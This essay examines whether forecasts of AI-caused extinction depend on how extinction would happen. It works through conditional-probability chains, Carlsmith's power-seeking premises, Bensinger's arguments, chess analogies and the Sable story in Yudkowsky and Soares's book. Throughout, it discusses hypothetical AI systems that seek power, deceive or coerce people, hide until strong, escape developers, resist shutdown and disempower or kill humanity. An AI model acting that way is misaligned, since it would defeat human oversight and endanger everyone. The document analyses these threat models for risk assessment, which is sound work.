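# Whether forecasts of AI catastrophe depend on how extinction would happen

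## What a forecast of AI catastrophe is made of

A forecast of AI catastrophe is an estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence will kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Researchers and journalists often call it p(doom), and published values cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), a news explainer, lists 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, and 10–25% from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton are both among the scientists behind modern machine learning. LeCun gives no number in the article and calls doom far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton says 10–20% and adds that any such estimate is a wild guess.

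Disagreement over these numbers often starts when someone says that AI may kill everyone and a listener asks how. The speaker replies that it does not matter, just as a novice can expect to lose to a chess master without knowing the moves in advance. People who give this answer may still describe a scenario. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, narrates one particular disaster in its middle part. According to the review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the story comes with the caveat that it is only an example and that nobody can know for sure. That can sound evasive to a sceptical listener. Part of the trouble is that the listener may have meant any of three questions.

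### Three questions inside "how"

A person who asks how AI would cause extinction may want to know why an AI would act against people at all. The usual explanation is misaligned goals, which are aims an AI system pursues that its makers did not intend and would reject. The word "goals" does not imply feelings. In its review of the Yudkowsky and Soares book, the law and security publication Lawfare explains the word in the mundane sense in which a chess engine behaves as if it wants to win. The AI would not have to hate people, either. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect."

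The listener may instead accept that an AI could have bad goals and wonder how software would gain control over anything that matters. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, describes several ways. An AI could pay, persuade, deceive or threaten people into working for it. It could influence politics, develop better technology, or coordinate with copies of itself more closely than human groups can. Carlsmith notes that its main route to power could be largely peaceful, for example by supplying goods and services that people want to buy. Axios reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that present systems could not cause humanity to lose control, and that an AI would need to be much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown to do so.

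The extinction mechanism is the physical way in which all humans would die, such as disease, war or loss of a habitable climate. It is hard to specify. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people live scattered across the globe, depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, and might adapt after a severe disaster. An AI that wrecked the world's institutions would still need another way to kill the survivors.

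A pathway is the whole chain of events from an AI's deployment to the final outcome, and the extinction mechanism is only its last part. It is easy to mistake an answer about one part of the chain for an answer about another. Axios asks, "So how would AI kill us all, exactly?" and answers with a mix of AI systems that evade oversight and copy themselves, weapons in the hands of malicious people, and attacks on infrastructure. Most of that concerns control or large-scale harm, and none of it explains why no one would survive.

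### Which outcome the number describes

Four outcomes appear in these forecasts, often under the single word "doom."

- **Extinction** means that no living human remains. A disaster that killed billions of people would fall short of it.
- **Takeover** means that AI systems gain control over humanity that humans cannot reverse, whether or not anyone dies.
- **Disempowerment** is the permanent loss of human influence over the future. People could survive it, even in comfort.
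- **Existential catastrophe** covers extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

Takeover and disempowerment overlap heavily, but takeover refers to what AI systems gain and disempowerment to what people lose. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gradual route to disempowerment in which institutions hand one decision after another to automated systems, each time for a sensible reason, until there is no realistic way to take the decisions back. This could happen without anyone noticing a moment of takeover. They also count an irreversible collapse of civilization as an existential outcome, though some people would survive it.

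Existential catastrophe is the only one of the four that contains a value judgment. Carlsmith, loosely following the philosopher Toby Ord, uses the term for an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to human civilization. Someone who expected AI systems to build a splendid world after disempowering humans might accept that disempowerment would happen but deny that it would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith does not share that optimism, but he makes the step from disempowerment to catastrophe a separate premise.

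Writers on the subject do not always distinguish these outcomes. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) say in a footnote that p(doom) typically refers to human extinction within this century, but their formula for it counts both extinction and permanent disempowerment. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) openly uses one shorthand for both extinction and disasters that would kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, because such disasters might lead to extinction. Percentages given without a definition are therefore hard to compare. Growiec and Prettner list Hinton's estimate as about 50%, while Axios lists it as 10–20%. He may have changed his mind, or he may have answered two different questions.

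A forecast's end date also matters. Carlsmith forecasts to 2070, and many others to 2100. If an AI took control in 2065 and let humanity die out over the following century, that would count as a takeover but not an extinction by either date.

### The forecast as a product

Conditional probability makes it possible to show what each disagreement does to the number. It is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. The chance that a randomly chosen person speaks Portuguese is small; the chance that the person speaks it, given that he or she lives in Lisbon, is close to one. In symbols, P(B | A) is the probability of B given A, and the probability that both happen is P(A) × P(B | A). The rule extends to longer chains as long as each factor assumes everything before it. For extinction caused by an AI with misaligned goals, the chain is:

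P(extinction) = P(very capable AI) × P(misaligned goals | very capable AI) × P(takeover | very capable AI with misaligned goals) × P(extinction | takeover)

The final condition is shorthand for a takeover by such an AI. "Very capable" means far more capable than humans, up to and including superintelligence. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task.

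Suppose the four factors are 0.8, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5, numbers invented only to show the arithmetic. Out of a thousand imagined futures, 800 contain a very capable AI. In 240 of those the AI has misaligned goals, in 120 of those it takes over, and in 60 of those everyone dies. The probability of takeover is therefore 0.12 and the probability of extinction is 0.06.

Sienicki and Sienicki note that multiplying in this way does not require the events to be independent. The conditional probabilities account for the dependence, as long as the forecaster does not substitute unconditional ones. For example, replacing the third factor, 0.5, with the overall probability of takeover, 0.12, would count the earlier steps twice and give an extinction risk of about 0.014 instead of 0.06.

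The table changes one invented factor at a time and keeps the chance of very capable AI at 0.8 and the chance of takeover by a misaligned AI at 0.5.

| Misaligned goals, given very capable AI | Extinction, given takeover | Resulting P(takeover) | Resulting P(extinction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.108 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
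| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

Raising the last factor from 0.1 to 0.9 multiplies the probability of extinction by nine but leaves the probability of takeover unchanged. Changing the probability of misaligned goals changes both. So the extinction mechanism matters to a forecast of extinction but not to a forecast of takeover. Two people who agree that the probability of takeover is 0.12 may still disagree about how an AI could reach every last human. Their dispute affects only the probability of extinction, which could be anywhere from zero to 0.12. If the listener in the opening exchange doubts that software could gain control, or would have any reason to try, that doubt concerns an earlier factor and lowers both probabilities.

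Takeover and extinction are not entirely separate parts of a forecast. Carlsmith treats widespread destruction, "and even extinction," as one possible way an AI could disempower humans. If an AI would gain control by killing people, any reason to doubt the killing is also a reason to doubt the takeover.

A difference in the forecast may also matter little to what people should do. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that large fractions of humanity would die in a takeover but that literal extinction seems unlikely. It adds that raising the chance of extinction given takeover from 10% to 90%, the range in the table, probably should not change a person's actions much on typical worldviews. That is a judgment about priorities, and the extinction forecast still differs ninefold across that range.

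### Where the published forecasts put their factors

The best-known forecast in this form is Carlsmith's. His argument is conjunctive, meaning that its conclusion needs every premise to be true, and it has six premises, each conditional on those before it. He gave a 65% probability that AI systems able to plan, and to understand what power would do for them, become feasible by 2070; 80% that there are strong incentives to build them; and 40% that safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to deploy. He then gave 65% that some deployed systems seek power in ways that do serious damage (roughly, over a trillion dollars' worth), 40% that this grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity, and 95% that such disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. The product is about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

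No factor in that chain concerns whether anyone dies. A reader convinced that no extinction mechanism could kill everyone would have to leave Carlsmith's figure almost unchanged, unless the same doubt also made the step to disempowerment seem less likely.

Growiec and Prettner arrange the factors differently. They begin with the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people (p₁), and then take the chance that it takes over (p₂). Only after that do they ask whether its goals are misaligned (p₃), because in their account people may hand over decisions willingly, to cut costs or keep up with competitors. An AI that starts with good goals can still end in disaster if it later goes wrong and cannot be corrected (p₄). Their formula adds the two routes:

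p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 0.5, p(doom) is about 19%. If transformative AI is certain, takeover and misalignment are each 0.3, and failure of correction is 0.5, p(doom) is about 20%. Two people could therefore report almost the same p(doom) even though one gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving and the other is certain it will. Growiec and Prettner chose these values as illustrations. They know of no experts who have estimated the four factors separately, so it is hard to tell from experts' overall p(doom) estimates where they disagree.

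Critics of the argument attack different factors. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, groups some of them by the premise they reject. Some doubt that sufficiently powerful systems are feasible by 2070, some question whether the worst kind of disempowerment would happen, and some deny that a future without humans would be a catastrophe. His own objection concerns goals. He grants that power would help an AI achieve many aims. But money would help him achieve many of his, and he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. A forecast of disempowerment depends on AI systems wanting power enough to accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity in order to get it.

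The factors in a forecast depend on how broadly "misaligned" is defined. Thorstad gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. If such trivial faults count, nearly every AI is misaligned, and the second factor in the invented example might rise from 0.3 to 0.9. The added cases pose no threat, so the third factor would have to fall from 0.5 to about 0.17, leaving the probability of takeover at 0.12. A forecaster who uses the loose meaning for the second factor and the strict meaning for the third will triple the estimated risk.

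The four-factor product covers only catastrophes caused by an AI pursuing its own goals. It omits, for instance, people using an obedient AI to build weapons, a danger that Nielsen attributes to the power such systems give to whoever uses them. A low result therefore does not show that the total danger from AI is low. Carlsmith also cautions that assigning conditional probabilities to a long series of premises may itself introduce biases.

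Participants in the debate take three positions on whether a forecast of AI catastrophe must explain how extinction would happen. Soares and Yudkowsky hold that the forecast follows from the general premises that AI will become far more capable than humans and that its goals will conflict with human survival, without any particular pathway. Sienicki and Sienicki require a pathway, with a separate argument for each step towards extinction. Others value specific scenarios mainly because they show what to prevent, and expect them to change the overall estimate much less.

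## The view that goals and capability settle the forecast

People who hold this view think nearly all the uncertainty in a forecast comes from its first two factors, whether a very capable AI arrives and whether its goals are misaligned. If both happen, they expect takeover to follow almost automatically, whatever the method. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction as well as takeover. According to the publisher's description, a superintelligence in conflict with humanity "would crush us," and the contest "wouldn't even be close."

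### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares call the book's introduction "Hard Calls and Easy Calls." A hard call is a question about the future whose answer depends on details that nobody can know in advance, while an easy call has the same answer however the details turn out. Their example of an easy call is an ice cube in warm water. Nobody can work out the path of every molecule, but anyone can predict that the cube will melt. They say of such cases that "we know where almost all paths lead" (quoted in Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*). Almost all paths lead to melting because the molecules have vastly more possible arrangements in which the ice has melted than in which it has survived, and nearly every sequence of collisions carries heat from the water into the ice.

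AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) says the easy prediction is that if people build superhuman AI, they will lose control of it by default. The date and the technology are hard to predict. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are uncertain about the date. On the book's website, in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they write that it is difficult to say which technologies a superintelligence would invent, but easier to say that those technologies would come close to the limits of physics. Another page, *Why did you pick this setup?*, gives the general rule: "When almost all pathways have the same endpoint, that endpoint is predictable."

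*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that physics constrains energy production so tightly that people have probably already considered anything a superintelligence might build to produce energy. If other technologies are similarly constrained, forecasters could partly predict the means of a takeover by ruling some out and examining the rest.

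Quirk likes the distinction but thinks the ice cube analogy implies as much confidence as we have in a natural law, which is probably more than Yudkowsky and Soares have. A further objection is that physicists know the possible arrangements of the molecules and how to count them, but nobody has a list of the pathways that could follow the arrival of superintelligence, or an agreed way to weigh them against each other. The claim that almost all of these pathways end badly therefore has to rest on premises about what such an AI could do and would try to do.

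### Bensinger's ten premises

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), listed his premises in MIRI's 2023 *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. He uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) mainly to mean an AI that can do science and engineering across the board at a human level.

1. **Such an AI would soon far exceed humans.** People have small working memories, and evolution never selected their brains for mathematics. Software, by contrast, improves with more computing power. Bensinger cites the board game Go, in which programs took about a year to go from losing to the weakest professionals to being unbeatable by the best.
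2. **The danger lies in the plans.** Most plans that would achieve something extremely difficult would also be deadly to people, whether or not the system that makes them is conscious.
3. **Present methods do not produce human-like planners.** Bensinger expects machine learning to yield systems whose plans resemble random samples more than the work of a civilization of brilliant humans.
4. **Human decency depends on complicated machinery in the brain.** Developers would have to reproduce that machinery or find a substitute. Raising an AI like a child would not be enough.
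5. **It could arrive soon.** In 2023 he thought that 5 or 15 years was quite possible and that 50 or 150 was unlikely. News that it was 200 years away would have made him an optimist.
6. **Nobody knows how to give it the intended goals.** He saw little improvement over the previous ten years.
7. **Complex new software usually fails.** Its makers meet unpleasant surprises far more often than pleasant ones, and competition leaves them less time to deal with them.
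8. **Few people were taking the problem seriously.** Bensinger dates this to April 2023 and adds that people can change it.
9. **Training acts on behavior.** Developers can reward what a system does but cannot write its goals directly. Nor can they supply real examples of the system killing people in order to train it not to.
10. **The necessary tools are far out of reach.** For example, nobody can inspect an advanced system's internal workings and confirm that it is thinking only about the contents of one room.

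None of Bensinger's ten claims is about how extinction would happen. The first and fifth concern the arrival of very capable AI, which is the first factor in the forecast, and most of the others concern its goals. Bensinger does not present the list as a conjunctive argument, and he says the risk could be high even if some of the claims were false. He considers the situation "extremely dire, but not hopeless," and concedes that the exact level of risk depends on details.

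The second premise means the argument doesn't need to specify a particular plan. Bensinger starts from a nonviolent goal, inventing a fast computer emulation of a whole human brain. If all we know about a plan is that it would achieve this goal, we can still infer that it probably involves acquiring a great deal of knowledge and technology, because the project is so hard. That would be enough to do many other dangerous things. The plan is also more likely to work if it includes gathering resources and removing whatever might interfere. People are an obstacle in both respects, because they use land, energy and materials and might build a rival AI with a different aim.

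Brain emulation plays almost no part in that reasoning. An AI trying to prove a very hard theorem or cover a distant planet with telescopes would also benefit from more resources and less interference. Bensinger calls acquiring resources and preventing interference "convergent instrumental strategies". They are instrumental because they serve some further goal, and convergent because so many goals lead to them. The argument is about why an AI would have a reason to push people aside, not how it would do so. A defense against disease would therefore block one method without removing the reason.

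The premise covers only extremely ambitious goals, and Bensinger allows exceptions even among those. It also describes plans drawn at random from all the plans anyone could write down, and no company will choose its plans that way. Premise 3 has to link these random plans to the ones companies will choose, and Bensinger grants in a footnote that neither random plans nor human plans are a particularly good approximation of machine-learning systems. He argues that people trust plans because the plans they know are weak or come from human minds, and that neither reason will hold for very capable AI. A critic can accept this and still think that training removes most of the deadly plans. Thorstad's objection also applies, since an AI with a reason to want power may have other values that keep it from doing whatever it takes to get power.

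Bensinger's post also includes an exchange about how confident anyone can be in premises like these. Aryeh Englander told Yudkowsky that he understood the main arguments but not the certainty. Yudkowsky answered that uncertainty does not help a person who needs a difficult thing to go right, just as someone who is unsure how rockets work should not expect a rocket to land safely. Englander replied that under some rival theories, AI is not like a rocket at all, and that giving those theories any weight should lower the estimate. For example, a forecaster who gives half the weight to a theory that puts the risk at 95% and half to one that puts it at 10% should report about 53%.

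Yudkowsky would not give the optimists that weight. He argues that every hard problem attracts people who do not see the difficulty, so their presence is no evidence that the problem is easy. That is a fair reason not to rely on the number of optimists, but each optimist's argument still has to be judged on its content.

### The same view with a much lower number

Geoffrey Hinton also thinks the method is irrelevant. In June 2025 Steven Bartlett interviewed him on the podcast The Diary of a CEO, and The Singju Post published a transcript. Asked whether a superintelligence might turn countries against each other, Hinton said that it could get rid of people in so many ways that "it's not worth speculating about." He had just said that it would probably choose something biological that would not affect the AI itself. But he thought research should go into preventing it from "ever wanting to,"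 because nobody could stop it from "getting rid of us if it wants to." He compared present AI to a tiger cub, which is safe to keep only if its owner can be sure it will never want to kill anyone when it grows up.

Yudkowsky and Soares are far more pessimistic than Hinton, whose estimate is 10–20%, although all three expect a hostile superintelligence to win. The invented figures from the previous section show how people can agree that the method of extinction does not matter and still disagree widely about the total risk. If the chance of very capable AI stays at 80%, and takeover and extinction are certain once that AI has goals that conflict with human survival, then a 12.5% chance of such goals gives an extinction risk of 10%, a 25% chance gives 20%, and a 95% chance gives 76%.

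Hinton is unsure what AI will want. He told Bartlett that nobody knows whether developers can make AI systems that do not want to take over, and that the attempt might be hopeless or might succeed. His only example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. Fortune (2025) reports that he now hopes developers can give AI something like a maternal instinct. This remedy works entirely on the AI's goals, which fits his view that there is no hope of stopping it by force.

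His conditional also covers only an AI that wants to get rid of people, which already has a reason to kill them. An AI whose goals are merely misaligned may have no such reason, and whether it would kill everyone after taking control is a separate question.

### The chess argument

People who hold this view often defend it with a comparison to chess. Suppose a beginner is about to play Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. The argument has five steps.

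1. The beginner cannot predict Carlsen's moves. Anyone who could do that reliably would play as well as he does.
2. The beginner can predict that the moves will be good, because Carlsen's past games show that he finds moves that win.
3. The beginner can therefore expect to lose without knowing whether the end will come through a direct attack on the king or a slow advance of pawns.
4. Guarding against one line of attack barely helps, because Carlsen can choose another.
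5. A superintelligence would be to humanity as Carlsen is to the beginner, so people can expect to lose without knowing how.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has used a version of this argument. According to titotal's *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, Miles thought it pointless to go into the details of a fight with an AI because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent."

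In chess the inference is sound, and there are numbers behind it. The Elo system gives each player a rating based on past results. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score against B is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 0.91 per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. The blogger titotal, whose rating is about 1100, calculates a chance of 1 in 500 against a master rated 2200, 1 in 24,000 against Carlsen at 2853, and 1 in 1.3 million against Stockfish 14, a chess engine with an estimated rating of 3549. As titotal points out, these estimates are crude when the gap is so large, but they don't need to be precise to show who will win.

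Three facts support the prediction. First, the gap in skill has been measured from a long record of games of the same kind. Second, the rules are fixed, so both sides start with equal armies and neither can bring in a new kind of piece. Third, the game keeps rewarding skill at high levels, unlike noughts and crosses, where a careful child can draw against any opponent, however intelligent.

For step 5 to have the same support, the real world would need something to match each of these. It would need a measure of capability on which a gap between an AI and humanity predicts who would win a conflict, but existing benchmarks measure performance on tasks. It would also need a record of such conflicts, and no AI has ever fought humanity as a whole. Hinton's substitute is the relation between humans and other animals. He told Bartlett that anyone who wants to know what life is like for a less intelligent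 species should "ask a chicken." That is some evidence that intelligence brings power, but the comparison is limited because chickens did not design humans and cannot switch them off.

Unlike chess, the real world has no fixed rules or equal armies, and these differences help both sides. As titotal acknowledges, secrets, new technology, betrayal and a far larger choice of strategies all favor the more intelligent party. But an AI might begin with almost nothing, depend on people for electricity and hardware, and face every army in the world if people discovered it early. The chess argument shows that a person can reasonably predict a defeat without predicting the moves, but not that humanity is in the beginner's position, which is what sceptics dispute.

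### Chess with missing pieces

A chess player can test the effect of an unequal start. Strong players have long given weaker ones "odds" by starting without some of their pieces. The blogger titotal played full-strength Stockfish 14 on the website Lichess after removing pieces from the engine's side. Material advantage in the table is based on the conventional piece values, in which a queen is worth 9 points and a full side without its king is worth 39. The last column is titotal's estimate of the rating a player would need to do equally well from a normal start.

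| Missing from the engine's side | Human's material advantage | Human's win rate | Equivalent rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 14% | about 2% | about 2750 |
| Two bishops | 18% | about 50% | about 3549 |
| Queen | 30% | about 90% | about 3900 |

Without its queen, the engine won one game out of ten. The human's strategy was to avoid gross errors and exchange pieces at every opportunity. Even exchanges raise the human's relative advantage, which starts at 30%, with 39 points of material against 30. After each side has lost its bishops and knights, the totals are 27 and 18, a 50% advantage. The engine also has fewer pieces left to set traps with.

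The rook games went very differently, although a rook is worth only one point less than two bishops. The first draw took about 20 games and the first win about 30 more. A rook starts in the corner and usually becomes useful late in the game, so titotal effectively played the opening against Stockfish with equal forces. By the time the extra rook could take part, the engine had usually won back most of the difference. The lesson for AI would be that resources help humans only if they can use them before the AI catches up, and if they know how. As a child, titotal often lost to a much stronger father who was playing without his queen.

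These results refute a strong version of the chess argument, in which superior intelligence alone guarantees victory from any starting position. If that were true, Stockfish could beat an amateur without its queen. But, as titotal acknowledges, the games show very little about what advantage would be equivalent to an extra queen in a conflict with a real superintelligence.

The experiment is rough even as a measurement of chess, because it involved one player and few games, and the 2% rests on a single win. More seriously, Stockfish plays as if its opponent were as good as itself, so it avoids risky moves that a perfect player would punish, even when an amateur would probably fall for them. Developers have since trained versions of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, to play with missing pieces against fallible humans. In March 2025 the grandmaster Larry Kaufman estimated that a person would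 need a Lichess blitz rating of about 2550 to break even against such an engine without its queen, in games of five minutes a side plus three seconds a move. When writing the post, titotal had a blitz rating of 1200. Slower games would help the human, but the comparison suggests that an engine built for the task would have won most of the games it played without its queen.

So how large a handicap intelligence can overcome depends on whether the stronger player understands the weaker one. An AI trained on vast amounts of human writing might understand people very well. Even so, some handicaps are too large to overcome. Kaufman estimates that the strongest humans beat the specialized engine when it plays without a queen, and a lone king cannot win against anyone.

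One reader objected to another part of titotal's comparison, in which people discover the AI early, while they still have most of the resources. The reader argued that a hostile AI would not reveal itself when it was weakest, and that detecting deception is a contest of intelligence too. If that is right, the AI would choose when the conflict began. Whether it could stay hidden and build up its position would depend on its real-world capabilities, which can't be inferred from chess.

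Another post, *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, uses Stockfish to answer a different doubt, whether an AI with obvious weaknesses could defeat humanity. It presents a fortress, a position in which White has extra pieces but no way through Black's defenses. A beginner can see that Black will move the king back and forth until the game is drawn. Stockfish rates the position as winning for White until its search gets close to a draw under the rule that ends a game after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. Leela Chess Zero does no better on such positions.

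The blind spot hardly affects Stockfish's results. The post gives the engine a rating of 3700 against a human record of 2882, which makes it roughly a 100-to-1 favorite over Carlsen at his best. A commenter says the developers haven't fixed the problem because fortresses are rare and they haven't found the small gain in strength worth the extra complexity. By analogy, an AI could fail at things that people find easy and still win a conflict with them.

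This is a good reply to anyone who infers from a chatbot's silly mistakes that AI could never be dangerous, but not to titotal, who beat Stockfish in ordinary play with extra material and without needing a fortress. It also doesn't show that weaknesses never matter. A weakness in rare positions is harmless as long as the opponent can't bring those positions about, and a chess player seldom can against Stockfish. People who design, train and house an AI may have more influence over the situations it meets, at least at first.

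### What the extinction story is for

Yudkowsky and Soares devote a whole part of their book to one way extinction could happen, which may seem odd if the method does not matter. In Part II, a fictional company called Galvanic sets an AI named Sable to work on many mathematical problems. Sable escapes, expands its influence and becomes a superintelligence, and a global pandemic occurs along the way. The direct argument that humanity would lose comes earlier, in a chapter titled "We'd Lose." According to *Resources for Chapter 6* on the book's website, that chapter covers how an AI could win a fight and how it could threaten anyone while "stuck inside a computer."

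In *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares say the story is only an example because, although each choice they made in writing it may seem plausible, a handful of such choices makes the whole path very unlikely. They included a story because stories can persuade in ways that "dry reason cannot," and because they see value in imagining the future concretely. Where they could, they gave Sable several options at once, to suggest that the story would end badly whichever it took. They would have liked to explore more scenarios but had no room.

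*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* says that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and that the plot could then have jumped almost directly to superintelligence. It explains that the story takes a slower path because readers would probably have found that jump less believable. It adds that real events often seem unbelievable too. Few readers would have accepted a plot in which a company releases a pornographic anime companion and wins a defense contract while its most advanced chatbot calls itself Hitler, yet roughly that happened with xAI and its chatbot Grok.

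A video retelling of the Sable scenario shows how freely its details can change. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the video's makers had 40 minutes for the story and the book's main arguments, and that they dropped or simplified several plot points, including the mathematical problems and the repeated waves of the pandemic. They also made Sable more like current systems, because in the book it has abilities that today's models lack, such as reasoning in strings of numbers instead of words. Realism still mattered to the people presenting the argument, and 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists sources under the heading "How Realistic Is the Sable Story?"

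However, some of the story reflects what Yudkowsky and Soares believe about the real world. The website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies gives a short reason for each of their main choices. Some choices serve the narrative, but an objection to one that expresses a real belief could apply to many stories besides Sable's.

| Choice in the story | Reason the authors give | What a successful objection would affect |
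|---|---|---|
| It begins soon | Plausible and easy to write | Mostly this story |
| Galvanic is fairly careful | To give Sable a challenge | Mostly this story |
| Galvanic is not careful enough | Partly realism | The general claim that developers will fail |
| Sable has strange preferences | AI is liable to have unintended ones | The general premise about goals |
| No other AI is as smart | Partly realism | Every pathway that needs a single dominant AI |
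| The technology of the ending | Their best guess at what is physically possible | The general premise about capability, if no other technology would do |

The table helps explain why arguments about the story so often remain unresolved. A critic points to an implausible event, and the authors reply that it was only an example. That reply is right if the event is the timing of a wave of disease, since removing it changes nothing important. But a critic might instead doubt that one AI would be so far ahead of the rest, because several AI systems of similar ability might expose or obstruct one another. That objection would apply to many other stories as well, so the authors cannot answer it by saying this one was only an example. They would have to argue either that one AI would be far ahead or that people would also lose to several.

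Yudkowsky and Soares had already said that the Sable story is extremely improbable, so critics are also mistaken if they treat its improbability as a reason to lower the forecast. To lower it, they would have to show that the alternatives to a doubtful step are improbable too.

Some hostile reviews raise objections that would still apply if the book omitted the story in Part II. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls the book's case a "daisy chain of thought experiments" with unexamined premises, and says that such an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, faults the book for leaving questions open.

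People demand extraordinary evidence for whichever claim they find extraordinary. Jack Rabuck, whom Bensinger quotes, noticed this in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's four-hour interview with Yudkowsky. Patel thought extinction required a long chain of events, any of which might not happen, while Yudkowsky thought the same of survival. When Patel asked for predictions about the years before the end, Yudkowsky said he had none, because he could infer where the paths led but not which one the world would take.

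That answer is consistent with the chess argument, but it makes the forecast hard to check. A chess player's rating rests on thousands of finished games, and anyone can test it against the next one. When a forecast covers only the final outcome, observers have little to check it against before then. The evidence has to come from testing the premises separately, for instance by examining whether current training methods produce the goals developers intend.

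## The view that a forecast of extinction needs a pathway

Even if everyone agreed that AI will far exceed humans and that its goals will conflict with theirs, people who ask for a pathway would still want to know why the conflict would kill everyone. A country can lose its army, its government and most of its people without its population disappearing, and the same may be true of the world. On this view, anyone who forecasts extinction has to argue separately that a disaster would lead to it.

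### How a disaster could kill almost everyone and still leave survivors

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organization RAND, says he and two colleagues began as sceptics because people are adaptable, numerous and spread across the planet. The size of the population alone makes extinction difficult. A disease that killed 99.99% of 8 billion people would leave 800,000 alive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, so there would be about a hundred times as many survivors as necessary. To leave only 8,000, the disease would have to kill 99.9999%.

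That calculation treats everyone as equally exposed, but some people may escape exposure altogether. If N people are alive beforehand, a fraction r of them encounter the disease, and a fraction d of those die, then:

survivors = N(1 − rd)

Suppose the disease reaches 99% of people and kills them all. The remaining 80 million survive, and making the disease deadlier would not change that number. To cause extinction, it would have to reach them too, which is probably harder than reaching anyone else because they are likely to live in remote places or to have isolated themselves when they heard what was happening.

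History partly supports the dispersal argument. As Sienicki and Sienicki note, severe disasters have caused enormous losses without killing everyone, but that record does not guarantee recovery from the next one. Nobody was directing those disasters at the last survivors, whereas a hostile AI could search for them if it still worked after the collapse of the society that supplied its electricity and spare parts.

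*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disagreements about AI risk, describes one speaker's reasons for doubting that AI would cause human extinction. The speaker argues that AI systems cannot sustain themselves without human infrastructure, and expects superintelligence to arrive before that changes. If such an AI brought down civilization, it would stop running while some people survived. This argument depends heavily on the forecast about timing. An AI that understood its dependence might also avoid causing a collapse until it could run power stations and factories itself. In that case, the dependence would delay extinction without preventing it.

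### A separate argument for each step

Sienicki and Sienicki draw the route from an AI-related hazard to an existential outcome as a chain of arrows. In plain terms, its stages are:

1. An AI system, or someone using one, starts a hazardous process.
2. The process has serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread widely.
4. Attempts to stop them fail.
5. A catastrophe overtakes civilization as a whole.
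6. Efforts to preserve human life or to recover fail.
7. Humanity dies out, or suffers another existential catastrophe.

They write that "each arrow requires a separate empirical or theoretical argument," though they allow that some stages may coincide and that a pathway may enter the chain late. Without separate arguments, evidence for one arrow can be mistaken for evidence for the whole chain. For example, they cite Buldyrev and colleagues, who showed in 2010 how failures can cascade through networks that depend on one another, making the linked system more fragile than its parts. This supports the idea that damage could spread widely, if real power grids and communications resemble the models, but it does not show that people could never recover or that none would survive.

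However, the lack of an argument for a step does not make that step improbable. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability of extinction, and they warn that we can't infer much about the total risk from blocking one pathway until someone has examined the alternatives. Assigning the last step a probability of zero therefore requires an argument as much as assigning it 100% does.

Sienicki and Sienicki would like researchers to ask narrower questions than how likely AI is to cause extinction. They would ask how often people detect a specified dangerous behavior in time, how often they stop it when they do, and how often essential services recover after a given disruption. Researchers can study these questions without waiting for a catastrophe, but the answers would not transfer directly to the largest disasters. A town that recovers from a power failure usually has help from places that still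 have power, and after a global collapse there might be no such places.

Dubber and Lazar (2025) make a different complaint in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. They find the usual accounts of losing control of AI comparatively "vague and *a priori*," meaning that people reason from general principles with little observation. Their examples include Yudkowsky's 2012 argument that a superintelligence would pursue its own goals regardless of human welfare, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 argument that nobody could contain a superintelligence once it existed. Dubber and Lazar object that such arguments show that a catastrophe is conceivable but don't explain how a misaligned AI would cause large-scale damage. Readers learn little about what to do, and may conclude that they can wait for clearer signs of danger.

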